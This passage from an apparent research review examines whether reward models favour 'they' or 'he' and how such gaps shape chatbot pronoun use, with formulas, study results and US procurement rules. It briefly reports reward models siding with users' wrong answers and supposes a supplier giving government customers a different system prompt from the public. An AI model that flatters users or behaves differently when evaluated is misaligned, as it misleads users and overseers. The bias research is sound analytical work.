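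Elle also tried to make the models represent specific groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer stating the person's identity. The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the groups better without the added text. One likely reason is that ordinary preference data doesn't teach a reward model to change its ranking according to who is asking. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, notes that few datasets include the information about raters that a model would need to learn this. Elle's prompts about sex covered only "male" and "female", so they don't show whether stating a nonbinary identity would help.

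Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, report unfairness between groups in all eight reward models they tested, but their groups are academic fields, so the study offers no evidence about gender. They compared the scores of 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics and economics. Each abstract answered a different prompt, and standard training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. They also conclude that the best reward models are fairer, but they measure fairness by dividing the largest gap between fields by the average score, and this ratio depends on each model's arbitrary zero point.

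### Can retraining reduce the differences?

Li and colleagues propose a repair called FaRM. It takes pairs of answers written from the perspectives of different groups and retrains the reward model to score them equally, while keeping its parameters close to their original values:

loss = (1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (distance from the original parameters)²

A smaller λ puts more weight on equal scores. At λ = 0, a model could reach the minimum by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless. The researchers tried several values and reported the best result for each of two models. The table averages its four benchmark categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning):

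| Reward model | Average gap between groups | After FaRM | Benchmark score | After FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 65.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5 points | 3.1 points | 90.9 | 82.3 |

The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but both models became worse at recognising good answers. That loss of accuracy may account for some of the improvement in fairness, since a reward model that ranked answers at random would agree with every group half the time.

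A developer could apply the same method to pairs that differ only in "he" and "they". This would suit sentences where either pronoun is acceptable, but the training pairs would have to exclude sentences about people whose pronoun is stated. Otherwise, the model would learn to score the wrong pronoun as highly as the right one.

### From rater to pronoun

For a rater's attitude to affect a chatbot's pronouns, it has to pass through several steps, and the evidence for each is very different:

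| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A rater's background affects their attitude to "they" | The demographics of the six projects compared above don't record this attitude |
| The attitude affects the label | Groups differ in some general preferences, but these studies didn't isolate pronouns |
| The labels affect the reward | Tested for statements such as "I am a woman", where training on Reddit data gave different models the same preference |
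| The reward affects the chatbot's wording | Tested for texts about gender-diverse people, where implicit rewards predicted changes in the output poorly |

The underlying language model can also affect the reward independently of the raters, so a reward model that gives higher scores to "he" is not proof that its raters preferred it.

One experiment could test both whether raters' attitudes affect their labels and whether those labels affect a reward model's scores. Researchers would ask a large group of raters about their attitudes to neutral pronouns, then have them compare answers that differ only in the pronoun, with ties allowed. Starting from the same language model, they would train one reward model on the labels of raters who favour neutral pronouns and another on the labels of raters who don't. If the two reward models scored "they" differently in new sentences, the raters' attitudes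 would be the likely cause.

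## Does the scoring change how chatbots write?

In theory, a small but consistent reward gap between "they" and "he" can greatly change which pronouns a chatbot uses. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Studies of chatbots' writing record which pronouns appear but don't separate the reward model's influence from that of other training data, prompts and written rules.

### From a reward gap to a pronoun

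In reinforcement learning, the developer usually looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the average of ln(p/q), where p is an answer's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the starting model.

Take the two doctor answers, which differ only in "he" and "they". Moving a tiny amount of probability from the "he" answer to the "they" answer raises the average reward in proportion to the gap between their scores. It also raises the penalty, in proportion to

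β × [ ln(p_they / q_they) − ln(p_he / q_he) ]

At the best policy the gain and the cost are equal, since otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would help. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

p_they / p_he = (q_they / q_he) × e^(gap / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of "they" over "he" by e^(gap/β). DPO's implicit reward comes from solving the same equation for the reward instead of the probabilities.

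If the starting model writes "they" 30% of the time and "he" 70%, the odds of "they" are 0.43. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e, or 2.72, to 1.16, which raises the share of "they" to 54%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that people would choose "they" in 52.5% of comparisons. An almost even split among raters could thus move a chatbot from mostly "he" to mostly "they". The table shows the final share of "they" for other gaps and penalties, always starting from 30%:

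| Reward for "they" minus "he" | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 39% | 34% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 54% | 34% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 98% | 54% |

The published scores for English reward models can't go into this formula because they are log-odds, which don't measure the size of the gap. The formula also needs the β that the developer used with the reward model, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

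### Why real training may differ

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Real training stops earlier and learns from a limited sample of answers, which also differ in accuracy, length and tone. A score gap of 0.1 between pronouns is hard to detect among differences of 1 or 2, so the policy may have moved only part of the way when training stops. But if a developer drops the penalty, that removes the limit on the shift, and the higher-scoring pronoun could keep gaining until it almost replaces the other.

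The gap also varies from prompt to prompt, and answers with "they" may tend to differ in other ways that raise or lower the reward. If those answers are also more cautious, for example, the policy is trained on the combined difference in reward. A minimal-pair test measures only the part due to the pronoun.

A very rare word can stay rare even after its odds rise. If a chatbot writes "xe" once in a million answers, multiplying the odds by 2.72 yields about three in a million. The chatbot also has to write "xe" during training before the reward model can score it, so even a large bonus might never take effect unless the prompts mention people who use that pronoun.

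Best-of-N selection responds much less to a small gap in scores than reinforcement learning does. Suppose that scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, apart from a bonus of 0.1 for "they". Picking the best of four answers would raise the share of "they" only from 30% to about 32%. In the reinforcement-learning formula, score differences unrelated to the pronoun cancel out. The weaker effect of best-of-N selection may be one reason reranking hardly changed the balance of gendered forms in translation.

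### Do developers remove unwanted style preferences?

Developers test reward models for unwanted preferences, so they might remove a bias towards one pronoun before using the models to train a chatbot, though the record for better-known biases is not encouraging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

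| Bias | What the tests found | Did a simple correction work? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised them | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt | Yes |
| Position | Scores depended on where an option stood in a list | For three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models sided with a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they otherwise got right | Not without also reducing useful agreement |
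| Another model's writing style | Rewards correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model | Resistant |

Training a model not to prefer "he" could overcorrect, as happened with length. The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the resulting models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

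The correction Fein and colleagues propose needs no retraining. For uncertainty, it has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12".
2. Record the reward model's internal state at the end of each answer, just before the output layer turns it into a score. This state is a long list of numbers, h.
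3. Average the states for each kind of answer, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature.
4. When scoring a new answer, remove the part of its state that lies along that direction: h − (p·h)p.

Applying the length, position and uncertainty corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction also worked in best-of-N selection, where it reduced the average correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.10 to 0.04, with 64 candidates for each of 512 prompts.

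Fein and colleagues did not try this with pronouns, but a developer could build the direction from "they" and "he" versions of the same answers. If the output layer is linear, the average gap on those pairs would drop to exactly zero, because step 4 removes the whole difference between the two averages. The developer would therefore have to test the correction on new sentences to find out whether it works.

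Removing the direction might also remove preferences that the reward model should keep. For example, the model should score "they" above "he" when the prompt says that Alex goes by "they", and that preference could depend on the same direction. Agreement with the user was hard to correct for a similar reason, since it is right for some prompts and wrong for others.

The study examined reward models and the answers they select. It did not train any policies, so it doesn't show how much of each bias a chatbot would pick up.

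### What do chatbots write in ordinary tasks?

The chatbots tested in 2025 often added a gender that the user had not mentioned. For *ProText*, 100 native English speakers wrote 640 short texts, many of them messages or emails. Each text was about a person identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and referred to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or used no pronoun. In April 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite every text as journalism and, separately, to make it funnier.

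When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender that followed stereotypes. For example, a social worker became "the nice lady" and a salesperson became a "salesman". If the noun suggested neither gender, the models added "he" more often than "she".

The models also changed people's gender to fit assumptions about couples. In one text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband". In a few cases Gemini treated a singular "they" as plural, changing one roofer to "these guys" and a neighbour called Mr. Jackson to "the Jacksons".

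Errors were most frequent for people referred to by titles or family terms, but some of those cases are debatable. One text referred to Mrs. Thompson as "they", and GPT-4o's version used "she". *ProText* counts this as an error because it overrides the writer's pronoun. But "Mrs." suggests a woman, and a human editor might well have made the same change.

If the reward models behind these two chatbots favoured "they", the preference was too weak to stop the chatbots from adding "he" and "she". The same results could come from a reward model that favours "he", or from a starting model that used gendered pronouns so often that training only made them less frequent.

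### Why do tests of gender bias find more "they"?

Gao and Kreiss found that prompts resembling a test of gender bias push models towards "they" and away from "he". On their measure of how far each pronoun's probability moved, "they" scored 0.25 higher than "he", and "she" scored 0.11 higher than "he". Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although it had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

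The continuations with "they" mostly stayed gender-neutral. Only 1.5% revealed a gender a few words later, as in "They are a woman".

The size of the shift also depends on how researchers measure it. Gao and Kreiss found a larger shift when they counted the pronouns a model chose than when they compared probabilities. For example, if the probability of "they" rises from 48% to 52%, a model that always picks the most likely pronoun switches entirely to "they".

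A reward model could produce this pattern because its scores depend on the prompt. If it favours "they" more in prompts that look like tests, the formula would raise "they" mainly in those prompts. The five English reward models behaved somewhat like this, since an instruction moved nine of ten comparisons towards "they". But a chatbot could also learn the pattern from example answers. Gao and Kreiss name both instruction tuning and RLHF as likely causes, but their study can't separate the two because all six models they tested were instruction-tuned versions.

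A bias test run before and after training could therefore mislead anyone studying how rewards affect chatbots. It might show a large rise in "they" that users would never see when asking a chatbot to rewrite an email.

### When "they" is the wrong pronoun

A chatbot can also overuse "they". In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) count neutral language as misgendering when the system has access to a user's preferred gendered pronouns. *ProText* notes that ignoring a stated "he" or "she" in this way is a known slight against transgender people. A transgender woman who has asked for "she" may take "they" as a refusal to call her a woman.

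*ProText* includes some milder cases, in which the original used "he" but nobody had stated a preference. Models switched to "they" for a florist with "his card", a male hairdresser and a male graphic designer. The researchers saw this only when the job was stereotypically female or had no strong stereotype. Neutral wording can therefore follow stereotypes too, if a model keeps "he" for men in stereotypically male jobs and replaces it for other men. The paper's error rates exclude these cases because the benchmark always allows neutral pronouns.

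A reward bonus that ignores context would cause this kind of error. Suppose a reward model scores "they" 0.3 higher in every sentence, and β is 0.1. For a doctor of unknown gender, the share of "they" rises from 30% to 90%, which may be what the developer wanted. For a woman whose pronoun is known to be "she", it rises from 1% to 17%. The developer needs a reward model that scores "they" higher in the first case and "she" higher in the second, so the preference data must include both kinds of example.

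A language model can overuse "they" without being trained with a reward model. Bartl and colleagues examined versions of GPT-2 trained on text in which "they" had replaced every singular "he" and "she". After singular nouns, these models assigned "they" a much higher probability than other pronouns, even when the noun was masculine or feminine.

### Is the reward model responsible?

The best evidence would compare pronoun use before and after preference training, with everything else unchanged. Such comparisons are hard to find. Ovalle and colleagues compared models across training stages, but they measured negative regard in texts about gender-diverse people, not pronoun use.

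*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closer. It measured how strongly a model's choice of pronoun for an occupation correlated with the occupation's gender balance, at different amounts of RLHF training. More training had no clear effect on this correlation. Models trained for longer tended to put all their probability on one pronoun, either "he" or "she", rather than move towards neutral wording. But the models are several years old, and the experiment varied the amount of training, not the reward model's preference about pronouns.

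When researchers in the same study told the model to avoid gender stereotypes and had it reason step by step, it mostly chose neutral pronouns, although the instruction did not ask for them. A chatbot's system prompt, the hidden text that a developer places before every conversation, could have a similar effect. A user who sees "they" in an answer can't tell whether it comes from the system prompt, the example answers used in instruction tuning or the reward model.

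Fein and colleagues' correction could be used to isolate the reward model's effect. A researcher would copy a reward model, remove the pronoun direction from the copy, and train the same starting policy against each version, using the same prompts and settings. Any large difference in the two policies' pronouns would come from the reward. If the original favours "they" by 0.1, the copy has no preference and β is 0.1, the formula predicts that the odds of "they" should end up 2.72 times as high with the original as with the copy. A much smaller difference would mean that real training falls well short of the theoretical limit.

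### What do developers' written rules say?

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. This version drops most of the earlier style rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. Users rarely specify whether to call an unknown doctor "he" or "they", so models often have to use their judgment.

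Rules of this kind can also affect the reward model if the developer gives them to the raters or judges who label its training data. With fewer style rules, the raters' or judges' own preferences could have more influence on the wording.

### What do US procurement rules say?

The US federal requirements for ideological neutrality in AI include no rule on pronouns. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists "transgenderism" among its concepts. One of the order's examples is a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

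That example concerns a model's moral reasoning. The order bars developers from intentionally building ideological judgments into a model's outputs, except those that the user prompts or can readily see. It doesn't require developers to avoid "they" or ignore the pronouns people ask for. Using "they" at a user's request would seem to fall within the exception. It is less clear whether a developer could deliberately reward "they" in every answer, because someone would have to decide whether that is an ideological judgment or ordinary English usage.

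The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order, doesn't mention pronouns or gendered wording. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request basic documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and evaluation. They can also ask for system prompts, details of training after the initial stage, and the results of bias tests. These disclosures could help explain why a model uses one wording rather than another, but the memo doesn't require agencies to publish them.

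The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that in the final version the agency dropped a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and asked for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon, by contrast, kept the order's principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo in which the department calls compliance mandatory and supplies standard contract language.

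A supplier could respond by training its model to avoid "they", in case an official counts it as unsolicited ideological content. Or it could change only the system prompt for government customers, and the public version would write as before.
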